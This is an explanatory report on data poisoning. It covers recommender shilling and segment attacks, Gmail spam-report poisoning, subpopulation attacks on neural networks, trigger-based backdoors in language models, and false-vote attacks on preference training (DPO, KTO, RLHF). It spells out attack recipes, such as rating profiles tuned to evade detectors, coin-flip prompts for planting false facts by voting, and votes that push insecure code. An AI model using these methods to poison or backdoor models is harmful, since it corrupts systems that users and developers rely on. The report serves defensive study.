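Their attacks were also crude, though an average of errors doesn't show this. The 100 fake users made up little more than 1% of all users, but each rated all 3,404 films, so they supplied about a quarter of all the ratings. Lam and Riedl point out that an operator could easily catch them by looking for accounts with implausibly many ratings. The same 100 fake users had much less effect on the item-based system, where less than one target film, on average, appeared in a user's top 40.

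### The segment attack

Item-based systems remained resistant for about a year. In 2005, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues at DePaul University in Chicago designed an attack on them that was selective by user as well as by item. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* gives the example of a children's fantasy writer who would rather reach Harry Potter fans than readers of gardening books.

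Each fake account gives the highest rating to the target and to a few items that the chosen group is known to like, and the lowest rating to everything else. The target's ratings then resemble those of the group's favourites and differ from those of other items. An item-based system predicts from a user's ratings of similar items, so people who gave the favourites a 5 now get a high prediction for the target, while someone who disliked them may even get a low one. The attacker needs to know what the group likes, but anyone can look this up for films.

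The researchers used a smaller MovieLens collection, with 943 users and 1,682 films. Their segment was the users who had rated at least three of five horror films (*Alien*, *Psycho*, *The Shining*, *Jaws* and *The Birds*) 4 or 5. They pushed 50 films, one at a time, and averaged the results. Williams and colleagues report that about ten fake accounts, equal to 1% of the number of real users, raised the predicted rating in the item-based system by about 0.6 points within the segment. They saw "nothing remarkable" in the average over all users.

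The target also appeared in the segment's top recommendations much more often than after the earlier attack that imitated average ratings. Mobasher and colleagues got similar results for a segment built around Harrison Ford's films. When they varied how narrowly they defined the horror fans, the effect was strongest among people who liked three of the five films, still strong among those who liked two, and weaker among those who liked only one. The attack therefore worked better on a narrower group, whose reactions are easier to predict.

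The attack worked against user-based systems too. In another paper from the same year, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues add that an attacker needs little knowledge of the particular system. Williams and colleagues found that a recommender resisted the attack better if it sorted users into overlapping clusters and compared each person with the clusters instead of with individual accounts.

These numbers measure how far predictions moved, so they aren't error rates like target and collateral damage. A prediction that moved isn't necessarily wrong, since a horror fan might enjoy the film that the attacker promotes. But the numbers show that a handful of accounts can change a system's output for one group of people while the average across all users looks normal.

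### Catching the accounts instead of the harm

The same group built a detector that checked each account's ratings for signs of fabrication, without considering their effect on recommendations. The first of its two measures adds up how far an account's ratings differ from each item's average, giving more weight to items that few people have rated. The second is the account's highest rating minus the average of its lower ratings. For a segment attack account, which gives fives to the favourites and ones to everything else, that difference is 4, the largest possible, whereas most people's ratings are less extreme.

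Williams and colleagues trained a decision tree on these measures, using half the data with segment attacks added. They tested it on the other half, with an attack aimed at a different group of users. The detector caught all nine attack accounts and flagged an average of 0.7 of 943 genuine ones, a false positive rate of about 0.07%.

This is a far better result than RONI achieved against focused attacks, because detection was based on how odd an account's ratings looked, and a selective effect does not make them look any less odd. RONI measured damage on a sample, and the damage from focused attacks fell outside it. At the same false positive rate, a site with a million users would flag about 740 genuine ones, which staff could probably review by hand.

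But the researchers tested the detector on the same kind of attack it had learned from, with new victims but fake accounts built the same way. An attacker who knew about the second measure could give the other films threes instead of ones and reduce the difference to 2. Williams and colleagues expect attackers to adapt in this way, but argue that more realistic accounts will have less effect, so the attacker will need more of them and the attack's size will make it conspicuous. That is plausible for a broad attack, but an attack on a small segment has few honest ratings to outweigh, so it might still need few extra accounts. These experiments did not test that case. In their survey, *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that nobody has yet systematically matched defences to attacks. A related approach is to give contributors trust scores based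 on their record.

### Attacks on systems in use

The best public account of poisoning attempts against a large service is Google's *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them changed the filter's decisions, so the account is evidence that attackers try poisoning, but not that it works.

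He also describes attacks on a single target. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for the CNN app in Apple's and Google's app stores to lower its ranking. Sellers on black markets discuss how to use Google's complaint systems against a competitor. Some attackers buy fake likes for other people's content, either to hide the likes they buy for themselves or to get an innocent person punished.

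Google's remedies include limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, and comparing the old and new filters on the same traffic. Bursztein also recommends a "golden" set of examples that a new model must classify correctly before release. Like RONI's validation messages, this set can reveal a fault only in the kinds of mail it contains.

Among older cases, Lam and Riedl mention that people abused Amazon's recommenders at least twice and that eBay had continual trouble with sellers who bought good feedback from other members.

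These cases are not a fair sample of the attacks that happen. An attack becomes public only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and decides to talk about it, and selective attacks are less likely to be noticed or recognised. Google could see the Gmail attempts because they involved so many reports. The CNN campaign had a single target, but thousands of one-star ratings on a famous app are hard to overlook. A firm that never receives an invitation to bid, however, has no reason to suspect its spam filter. If attackers try both kinds equally often, and operators notice nine in ten broad attacks but one in ten selective ones, 90% of the known cases will be broad.

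The lack of known cases doesn't show that hidden ones are common, either. After the SpamBayes paper came out, Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a message to the filter's mailing list, wrote that a very similar attack had been public for four years and that he had not seen spammers use it. That attack stuffed messages with dictionary words, which he would probably have noticed. He suggested adopting RONI anyway, for "the less targeted form" of the problem. In the case of recommenders, a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were frequently promoting new films with fake ratings. Lam and Riedl looked hard for signs of this in their data and found none, which could mean either that the user was wrong or that the attackers had been careful.

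## How can a model go wrong on one group and stay right elsewhere?

SpamBayes kept a separate score for every word, so an attacker could change some scores and leave the rest alone. A neural network uses the same thousands or millions of parameters for every decision, and training on one wrong label adjusts almost all of them. Even so, poison aimed at one group of inputs often doesn't damage the model's decisions on others in experiments, because a flexible enough model learns partly separate rules for different kinds of input.

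### Rigid and flexible boundaries

We can picture each training example as a dot on a map, with similar examples close together. A classifier that chooses between two answers divides the map into two areas, and the line between them is its decision boundary. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, can only draw a straight line. If an attacker adds wrong labels in one small region, the line can fit them only by tilting or shifting, which puts other regions on the wrong side. The correct labels in those regions counteract this shift, so the attack either fails or causes errors in other regions too. A more flexible model can bend its boundary around the poisoned region.

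Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) showed this with artificial data in *Fragile Giants*. They flipped labels in one group of points until the wrong labels outnumbered the right ones two to one. The logistic regression boundary hardly moved, because nearby groups with correct labels held it in place. A neural network with two layers and 300 nodes bent its boundary to fit the poisoned group.

In the extreme case, a model sorts inputs into groups and gives each group whichever of two labels is more common among its training examples. If a group has 180 correct examples, adding 181 wrong ones reverses the answer for the whole group. Every other group keeps its answer, so there is no collateral damage. Jagielski and colleagues call such a model locally dependent, and their theorem on the limits of defence depends on this property.

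Real networks are only partly local. Gupta and colleagues describe how local a network is with a number, δ, which is the largest difference they allow between the probabilities of the model's prediction for one training example and its prediction for a random member of the same group. At δ = 0, predictions for the whole group change together, as in the majority model. Gupta and colleagues expect larger networks to have a smaller δ, based on an argument by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. He argues that real data contain many rare kinds of example, some of which occur only once, so a model has to memorise them to do well on similar cases later. The same ability lets a model memorise a cluster of wrong examples.

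### Attacks on clusters

Jagielski and colleagues were the first to formally define attacks on subgroups and test them on real data. Their attacker can add training examples but cannot see or change the existing ones. The attacker also has a separate sample from the same source and, in most of the tests, knows what type of model the victim uses.

The attacker can choose a slice in two ways. The first uses annotations, such as race and age band for photographs of faces. In the second, which needs no annotations, the attacker trains a model on the separate sample and records the list of numbers that its last layers produce for each example. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups examples with similar lists into 100 clusters. To attack a cluster, the attacker takes examples that belong to it, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the victim's training data.

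The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), UTKFace (faces, classified by gender), IMDB (film reviews, classified as positive or negative) and UCI Adult (census records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000). For the first three, they compared a small model with a large one. On faces and reviews, both models started from the same pretrained network, but the researchers retrained only the last part of the small one and all of the large one. On CIFAR-10, the small model was a simple network trained from scratch, and the large one was VGG-16, a pretrained image network with about 134 million parameters.

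The table gives averages for the five worst-hit clusters, with one poisoned example for every clean one in the cluster. We calculated the last column with the dilution formula, assuming each cluster makes up 1% of the traffic.

| Data and model | Poisoned examples | Target damage (points) | Collateral damage (points) | Fall in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 121 | 32.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
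| CIFAR-10, large | 181 | 61.6 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Faces, small | 48 | 13.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Faces, large | 38 | 38.5 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Reviews, small | 171 | 2.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Reviews, large | 136 | 12.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Census records | 45 | 34.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The large CIFAR-10 model was trained on 25,000 clean images and 181 poisoned ones, a ratio of 0.7%. The poisoned images raised the error rate by 61.6 points in the targeted clusters and by 1.3 points on all other images. The reviews were harder to poison, but doubling the amount of poisoned data increased the added error in the targeted clusters for the large model from 12.9 to 30.3 points.

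These are the worst five clusters out of a hundred, so a typical cluster may have lost much less accuracy. An attacker who doesn't care which slice to damage can look for a vulnerable one by testing attacks on their own model. The firm that wants an assistant to give bad legal advice can't choose its slice this way. When Jagielski and colleagues used annotations instead of clusters to define the slices, the five worst-hit groups in the census data lost 21 points of accuracy at the same dose, compared with 34 for clusters. At twice the dose, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

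Some of the groups were also very small, so their individual figures are unreliable. Accuracy on the face group that was easiest to attack, defined by race and age, fell from 100% to 60% at each of three doses. The identical results suggest that the test set contained only a handful of these people.

Two further tests support the view that the attack exploits groupings the model already has. In the small CIFAR-10 model, clusters based on raw pixels gave 18.7 points of target damage, while clusters based on the last layer gave 32.7. Pixel-based clusters contain images that look alike in colour and layout, whereas last-layer clusters contain images that the network treats alike and whose labels it is therefore likely to change together. When the researchers attacked the large model using clusters from a different network, ResNet-50, target damage fell from 61.6 points to about 16, though collateral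 damage stayed below 2. An attacker who has to guess how the victim's model groups its inputs can therefore still do damage, but much less.

### Side effects dominate the average

For the large CIFAR-10 model, the fall in average accuracy is:

0.01 × 61.6 + 0.99 × 1.3 ≈ 0.6 + 1.3 = 1.9 points

About two thirds of the fall in average accuracy comes from errors outside the targeted group, although the error rate rose 47 times as much inside the group as outside it. For the large face model, errors outside the group account for nearly nine tenths of the fall. An operator who watches only the average would mostly be seeing the attack's effect on everyone else.

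By the formula used earlier for the weekly assistant, an operator would need about 2,100 checked answers to detect a rise in the error rate from 13.7% to 15.6%. If the attacker could eliminate the collateral damage and keep the same target damage, the operator would need about 19,500.

Part of the measured collateral damage may be due to chance. The small review model did slightly better outside the slice after the attack, probably because of ordinary variation between two training runs.

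### Why some slices resist

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied why some slices are easier to attack than others. They used a linear support vector machine, which, like logistic regression, can only draw a straight boundary. For each slice, they looked for the smallest amount of poison that made the model misclassify half the slice, and expressed that amount as a share of the whole clean training set.

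The attack was stronger than simple label flipping. It starts with a target model, a version of the classifier that gets the slice wrong, and then builds examples that pull training towards that version. For one slice, the attack needed 87 poisoned examples when the target fitted the rest of the data well, and 647 when it fitted badly. Every correctly labelled neighbour that ends up on the wrong side of the boundary pulls training away from the target. In a rigid model, an attack that causes collateral damage therefore needs more poisoned examples and is easier to notice.

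This suggested a way to predict how hard a slice is to attack:

loss difference = L(wrong model) − L(clean model)

L is the training loss on the clean data, which measures how badly a model fits them. The "wrong model" is the best-fitting model the researchers could find that misclassifies at least half of the slice. If its loss is only slightly higher than the clean model's, a model can get the slice wrong and still fit nearly everything else. This difference in loss correlated strongly with the amount of poison required, both in 12,317 slices of artificial data and in 2,736 slices of the census data. The size of the slice and the clean model's accuracy and loss on it did not correlate strongly with that amount.

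When the two classes were hard to separate, nearly all slices were easy to attack, because many of their members already lay close to the boundary. In well-separated data, attacking the slices that Rose and colleagues illustrate took poison equal to 5% to 36% of the training set. They divided each data set into 16 clusters, so an average cluster held about 6% of the data. The hardest slice took nearly six times as many poisoned examples as an average cluster contained. The fine-tuned VGG-16 network lost more than 60 points on its most vulnerable clusters with only one poisoned example per clean one.

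It is hard to tell from a slice's description how vulnerable it is. In the census data, one slice was women in clerical jobs whose relationship status was "not in family", and another was women in the same jobs recorded as "unmarried". The slices were of similar size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Yet attacking the first required poison equal to 7% of the training set, while attacking the second required only 2%. Rose and colleagues found a partial explanation. All their slices consisted of people on lower incomes, and a slice was easier to attack if many people with the same listed characteristics earned more than $50,000, because those people's correct labels already pulled the boundary in the attacker's direction. But even among slices where this proportion was similar, the amount of poison required varied widely.

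All this concerns linear models. A flexible model would probably have a small loss difference for many more slices, since it can change its predictions in one region with little effect on them elsewhere.

### Are larger models more exposed?

In all three of Jagielski and colleagues' comparisons, the large model suffered more target damage than the small one. But the large models also differed in design or had more of their layers retrained. Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on models that were more alike, using the census data, internet comments to be classified as toxic or not, and celebrity photographs to be classified by gender. When they flipped half the labels in a slice, the largest models suffered 82% more target damage than the smallest on the census data and 27% more on the comments, with no difference on the photographs. When they flipped two thirds, the gaps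 grew to 89%, 45% and 22%. These are relative differences, not percentage points.

Model size mattered most for medium-sized slices. When two thirds of the labels were flipped in a slice of 314 harmless comments annotated "buddhist", BERT Tiny, the smallest language model tested, lost 2 points of accuracy on that slice, while the larger BERT Medium lost 82. On the largest slices of comments, the models differed by only about 2 points, because there was enough poison to move even a rigid decision boundary. Damage to the smallest slices was low in every model, averaging 4 points for comments and 9 for photographs. Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks on very small groups defined by meaning don't work, because the model doesn't apply the wrong labels to the whole group.

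This does not necessarily contradict Rose and colleagues, who found no link between a slice's size and its vulnerability, because the two groups measured different things. Rose and colleagues looked at how much poison each slice needed as a share of all the training data, while Gupta and colleagues gave each slice poison in proportion to its own size. With two thirds of the labels flipped, the slice of 314 comments contained about 209 wrong labels, and a slice of 5,541 comments contained about 3,700. Average damage was 48 points in the smaller slice and 79 in the larger one. Damage may have been greater in the larger slice simply because it contained more wrong labels.

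The damage also varied between data sets. Among slices that made up about 3% of the training data, the largest model lost up to 80 points on the census records, about 35 on the comments and about 25 on the photographs. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the damage depends on how directly the input reveals who belongs to the slice. A census record states a person's education and sex, whereas a network has to infer age from a photograph. If they are right, a subject such as law should be relatively easy to attack, because legal questions contain distinctive words.

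These models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, poisoned two versions of the language model Llama 2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. As they added more poisoned data, the damage grew in much the same way in both versions, possibly because extra capacity makes little difference once a model is flexible enough to learn the wrong behaviour separately.

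### How many poisoned examples a language model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that an attacker can plant a simple backdoor in a language model with very little poison, even though the model learns from a huge amount of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

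Fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns such a model into an assistant, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of harmless training examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, including those with a phrase similar to it, and did about as well as an unpoisoned model on standard tests.

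A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), presents this as a rule about poisoning in general, in which the number of poisoned samples matters and their share does not. The experiments support it only for backdoors. In indiscriminate poisoning, the share clearly does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a random share ε of all training text and measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

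Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

Both C and a were higher in larger models. If the number of poisoned documents stays fixed while the training data double, the poisoned fraction ε halves and the damage falls by a factor of 2ᵃ. A fixed number of documents would therefore do less general harm as data sets grow.

Local decisions probably explain the difference. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding clean text provides no examples that contradict the backdoor. An indiscriminate attack has to compete with all the clean data. A selective attack without a trigger falls between the two because it competes with the correct examples in its own slice, which usually grow in number with the data set.

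The medical evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. *Poison the AI Well*, an article by Futurism, quotes researchers who replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which increased harmful content by 4.8%. Their study, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, used eight times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed and had a much weaker effect, although the two studies measured different behaviour. The false articles competed with a great deal of accurate text about vaccines. The medical attack used no trigger, so it is closer to the attack on legal questions. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks.

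Yang and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data for one medical task at a time. After training only on poisoned examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended vaccines to 20% of patients, compared with 99.5% after clean training. The effect grew with the poisoned share of the data. When the attack made models recommend unnecessary X-rays and CT scans, the effect levelled off only once about 75% of the data was poisoned. But the number of poisoned examples apparently rose along with their share, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of the two mattered.

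The vaccine attack lowered the score on one general medical test from 73.6% to 69.9%, and an attack that promoted dangerous drug combinations lowered the score on another from 67.7% to 61.2%. Yang and colleagues describe the loss on such tests as absent or minor, but both drops exceed three standard errors, so they are probably real side effects of the attacks. An operator who ran those tests before release might have noticed the drops.

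As with backdoors, a language model can learn a narrow exception and behave normally otherwise. It is still uncertain whether a few hundred examples would be enough without a trigger. To find out, researchers would have to keep the number of wrong legal answers fixed while adding more and more correct ones, and none of these studies did that.

Whether an attack needs a fixed number of false ratings or a number proportional to the genuine ones matters more as a service grows. If a service collects 100,000 ratings in a week and 1% concern legal questions, the attacker competes with about 1,000 genuine ratings. An attack that needs one false rating for each genuine one would require 1,000 false ratings there, and 100,000 at a service with 10 million ratings a week. If a fixed number is enough, a few hundred would work at either service.

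## What happens when a language model learns from ratings and preferences?

In most experiments on language models so far, the attacker wrote the text or example answers that the model learned from. Users of the weekly assistant have less power, because they can only approve or reject answers that the assistant wrote. A few hundred false ratings are a threat only if ratings alone can teach a model something new, which depends on how the developer uses the ratings in training.

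### From votes to training

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, describe two common methods. In the older one, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, so that the difference in scores predicts the choice:

Pr(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

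If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88%. The language model then writes answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model to earn higher scores while keeping it close to the original model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, and its score is a measure of how much more likely an answer has become during training:

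r(A) = β · log(probability of A under the new model / probability of A under the original model)

The developer chooses the constant β, and a lower value lets the new model move further from the original. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from single answers marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down instead of from pairs. Users of most services give feedback this way.

Outsiders' votes enter training as comparisons from hired annotators or as ratings from users. Developers differ in how directly they train on users' ratings. OpenAI added them to the reward signal in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in live service, reports that models trained to predict users' thumbs up were unsuitable as a reward signal. Users tended to vote at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. The ratio of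 positive to negative votes also varied so much between kinds of use that a reward model could predict votes from the kind of request alone, regardless of the answer's quality. The team used the votes only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that an attacker cannot insert false votes into group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), because it scores a model's answers with a fixed rule instead of votes. A fixed rule suits mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, but would be hard to write for legal advice.

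### What one user could insert

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a person with an ordinary account could do by voting. In one test, the attacker wants a model to describe a fictional animal, the wag, as real. The model would hardly ever do this unprompted, so to get something to vote for, the attacker asks it to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences, that the wag is an animal from the African jungle or that it is not a recognised species. The attacker gives a thumbs up whenever the false sentence appears. In a check on a much stronger model, GPT-5 wrote the false sentence in 43% of attempts.

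The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers using KTO. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. Before training, the model picked the false statement about the animal over a true one in 5% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. In the same kind of test, it picked false financial headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, in 34% of cases before training and 81% afterwards.

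The attack involving wags, a fictional animal, hardly changed the model's general performance. Its score on TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a standard knowledge test, stayed around 60%. But TinyMMLU has no questions about wags, so it can measure only whether the attack harmed performance on other subjects.

These success rates come from a choice between two statements, but users rarely ask questions in that form. When the researchers asked "What is a Wag?", the model went back to its original answers, even when as many as 2,000 of 5,000 votes were false. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap with DPO. After training with 10% poisoned comparisons, two models assigned the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of cases, but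 wrote such answers to new prompts only 30% and 7% of the time. This may be because DPO only has to raise the probability of one answer relative to another, so both can remain unlikely.

Code was an exception. Hillel and colleagues used votes to favour a line of code that turns off a security check when a program connects to a website. After only 200 false votes, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended tasks. They suggest that shifting a model between two things it already does is easier than making it contradict what it has learned. If so, the attacker of the weekly assistant has a fairly easy task, because the assistant already produces, by mistake, the false deadlines they approve.

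The number of false votes mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 false votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headlines in 73% of cases. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary votes did little to cancel the false ones because the ordinary votes were about other subjects. This fits the earlier finding about backdoors. On a popular subject, however, some genuine votes would directly contradict the attacker's, so a question that nobody else asks, perhaps about one small company, would be much easier to poison.

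Hillel and colleagues describe the results with DPO as comparable to those with KTO. But in the two-way choice, the DPO figure was far lower, at 11%. For open questions it was 5%, whereas the model trained with KTO on the same number of false votes still gave its original answers. These results don't show which method an ordinary user could poison more easily.

### How small a share is enough?

Often-quoted figures make DPO look much easier to poison than PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that 0.5% of their preference data (about 212 of 42,537 comparisons) is enough to poison a model trained with DPO, whereas earlier work on PPO needed at least 4%.

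The two figures are for different attackers. Both aimed for a backdoor that makes the model comply with any kind of harmful request when a trigger is present. But the attacker who needed only 0.5% first trained a model on the clean data, then flipped the comparisons that the model predicted with the most confidence. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned Llama 2 models' answers from 1 to 5. After the longest training, the rating was 3.42 with 0.5% of comparisons chosen this way, 2.26 with 0.5% chosen at random, and 3.43 with 4% chosen at random. Much of the gap between 0.5% and 4% therefore comes from how the comparisons were chosen. The earlier work had found that a similar selection method did not help against PPO.

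A user with a few accounts cannot choose comparisons to flip in this way, because it requires access to the whole dataset. The best comparisons to flip also differ between models, and the ones for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with the ones for the other two models tested. Without a trigger, an attacker who chose well still had to flip 25% of the data to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. The goal of that attack was to make the model more harmful in general, so the 25% figure doesn't apply to an attack on one subject.

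Work from 2026 doesn't establish a better threshold than 0.5%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* used 10% poison, twenty times as much, but produced the attacker's answers in only a minority of cases. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success with small amounts of poison in models that answer questions about images. Its attacker makes invisible changes to the training images but doesn't alter the votes, which remain correct, as the spam labels did in the attacks on SpamBayes.

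Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, offer a theoretical reason why no single percentage holds. They study a simplified form of DPO that describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features. Flipping one vote changes the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model, by the same amount at every stage:

change in gradient = β · (features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected answer)

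To steer training to a particular target, the attacker needs flips whose changes add up to a certain vector. Let G be the length of that vector, B the largest change from a single flip, and μ the greatest similarity between the directions of any two changes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (parallel). Then K flips cannot be enough to reach the target exactly if:

G² > B² · (K + μK(K − 1))

If G is ten times B, the attacker needs at least 100 flips when the comparisons are unrelated (μ = 0) and at least 10 when some pull in the same direction (μ = 1). Comparisons about a single subject are probably more alike than comparisons drawn from the whole dataset, which would help a selective attacker. A real attack may need many more flips than these minimums. In one test on real data, Yang and colleagues' algorithms moved the model to a chosen target by flipping 7 of 50 comparisons. But the researchers had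 built the target from 7 flips, so the test doesn't show how many an attacker with an independent goal would need.

Nika and colleagues found in a theoretical analysis that an attacker who adds comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the dataset. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* seems to contradict this, since it used 100 votes. A likely explanation is that the theory concerns attacks that aim to change the model's behaviour as a whole, while the 100 votes changed its answers on a few subjects.

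### Harm to speakers of one dialect

None of these attacks singled out a group of people. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, tested one that did. They fine-tuned several small models on ordinary instructions and answers mixed with poisoned examples, each pairing a prompt in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with a response expressing a racist stereotype. The experiment tests whether a model can learn to treat one dialect differently. It doesn't show what an attacker could do with votes, because the attacker here supplied complete examples.

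To measure the harm, the researchers gave each model the same prompts in AAVE and in Standard American English (SAE), then used an automatic classifier to score the answers for toxicity. The SAE prompts are a demanding test of selectivity because they differ from the attacked prompts only in dialect. The table gives the scores for two versions of Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The percentages are shares of the whole training set.

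| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B, AAVE | 1B, SAE | 3B, AAVE | 3B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 (0.1%) | about 4,000 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 (1%) | about 4,000 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 (5%) | about 4,000 | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |
| 50 (0.33%) | 15,000 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 (0.66%) | 15,000 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
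| 200 (1.31%) | 15,000 | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Abbas and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). At the highest dose in the smaller dataset, 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones, both models' answers became much more toxic for AAVE prompts than for SAE prompts. Qwen scored 24.1 for AAVE and 1.9 for SAE, and Mistral scored 20.0 and 0.5. Across all four models, AAVE prompts got the more toxic answers in 21 of 24 poisoned settings. But the clean models also tended to give more toxic answers to AAVE prompts, so only the large gaps are good evidence that the poison had an effect.

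The table doesn't support Abbas and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more vulnerable. The 3B and 1B models each had the higher AAVE score in three of the six poisoned settings. In four of the six, the 3B model was less toxic towards AAVE than before any poisoning. When the clean data increased from 4,000 to 15,000 examples, the same 200 examples had more effect on the 1B model and almost none on the 3B model. With one figure per setting, much of this could be chance variation between training runs.

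The attack was also more selective on some models than on others. If AAVE prompts were 1% of traffic, the attack on Mistral with 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 would raise the average toxicity score by about 0.4 points. The same attack on the 1B model would raise it by about 7.7 points, nearly all of it from answers to SAE prompts. An operator who watched average toxicity would probably notice the attack on the 1B model and miss the one on Mistral.

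A toxicity score can also miss harm inside the slice. Abbas and colleagues had GPT-4o check the answers for ten stereotypes, and it found them in many answers that contained no offensive words. For the 3B model at the 5% dose, it flagged 72% of answers to AAVE prompts. But for Qwen the share stayed between 32% and 42% at every dose, so some of what GPT-4o flagged may be bias the model had before the poisoning, or GPT-4o's own errors.

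### When broad damage doesn't show

An indiscriminate attack can also escape notice if the operator's measure is insensitive to it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, showed this for pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model. Pairwise accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred, so guessing gives 50%.

Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset, then trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on the result. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped. But the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, which guides a language model's training, shrank much faster. It halved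 at 16.3% swapped labels for the smaller model and at 32.6% for the larger one.

Randomly swapping votes can weaken the reward signal without lowering pairwise accuracy. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the reward model's formula, the best-fitting scores differ by log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. If an attacker swaps 20% of the votes at random, the share recorded for A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, and the difference falls to log(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. The difference is about half as large, but A still has the higher score, so pairwise accuracy counts the comparison as correct. With enough data, the order would change only if the attacker swapped more than half the votes.

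Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the corrupted reward models to pick the best one for each prompt. According to the clean reward model, the picks got worse as the share of swapped labels grew, and at 50% they were no better than random picks. But the corrupted models' scores for their picks kept rising as the number of answers to choose from grew, so an operator who relied on those scores would have seen steady improvement.

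This is an exception to NIST's observation that standard metrics usually reveal attacks on overall performance. Pairwise accuracy missed the damage because it ignores the size of the differences, not because of dilution, so measuring it separately for each subject would not have helped with Wu's random swaps. Statistical tests that compared the models' outputs with those of clean models detected even the 10% corruption, though an operator would need a model known to be clean, or several training runs.

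The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons, the smaller model reversed its preference in 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as after random swaps of half the labels (44%). Swapping the clearest 30% reversed only 23%. Pathmanathan and colleagues instead found that flipping the clearest comparisons did the most damage, but they were planting a backdoor, while Wu was weakening the whole signal. Which comparisons an attacker should flip may therefore depend on the attacker's aim.

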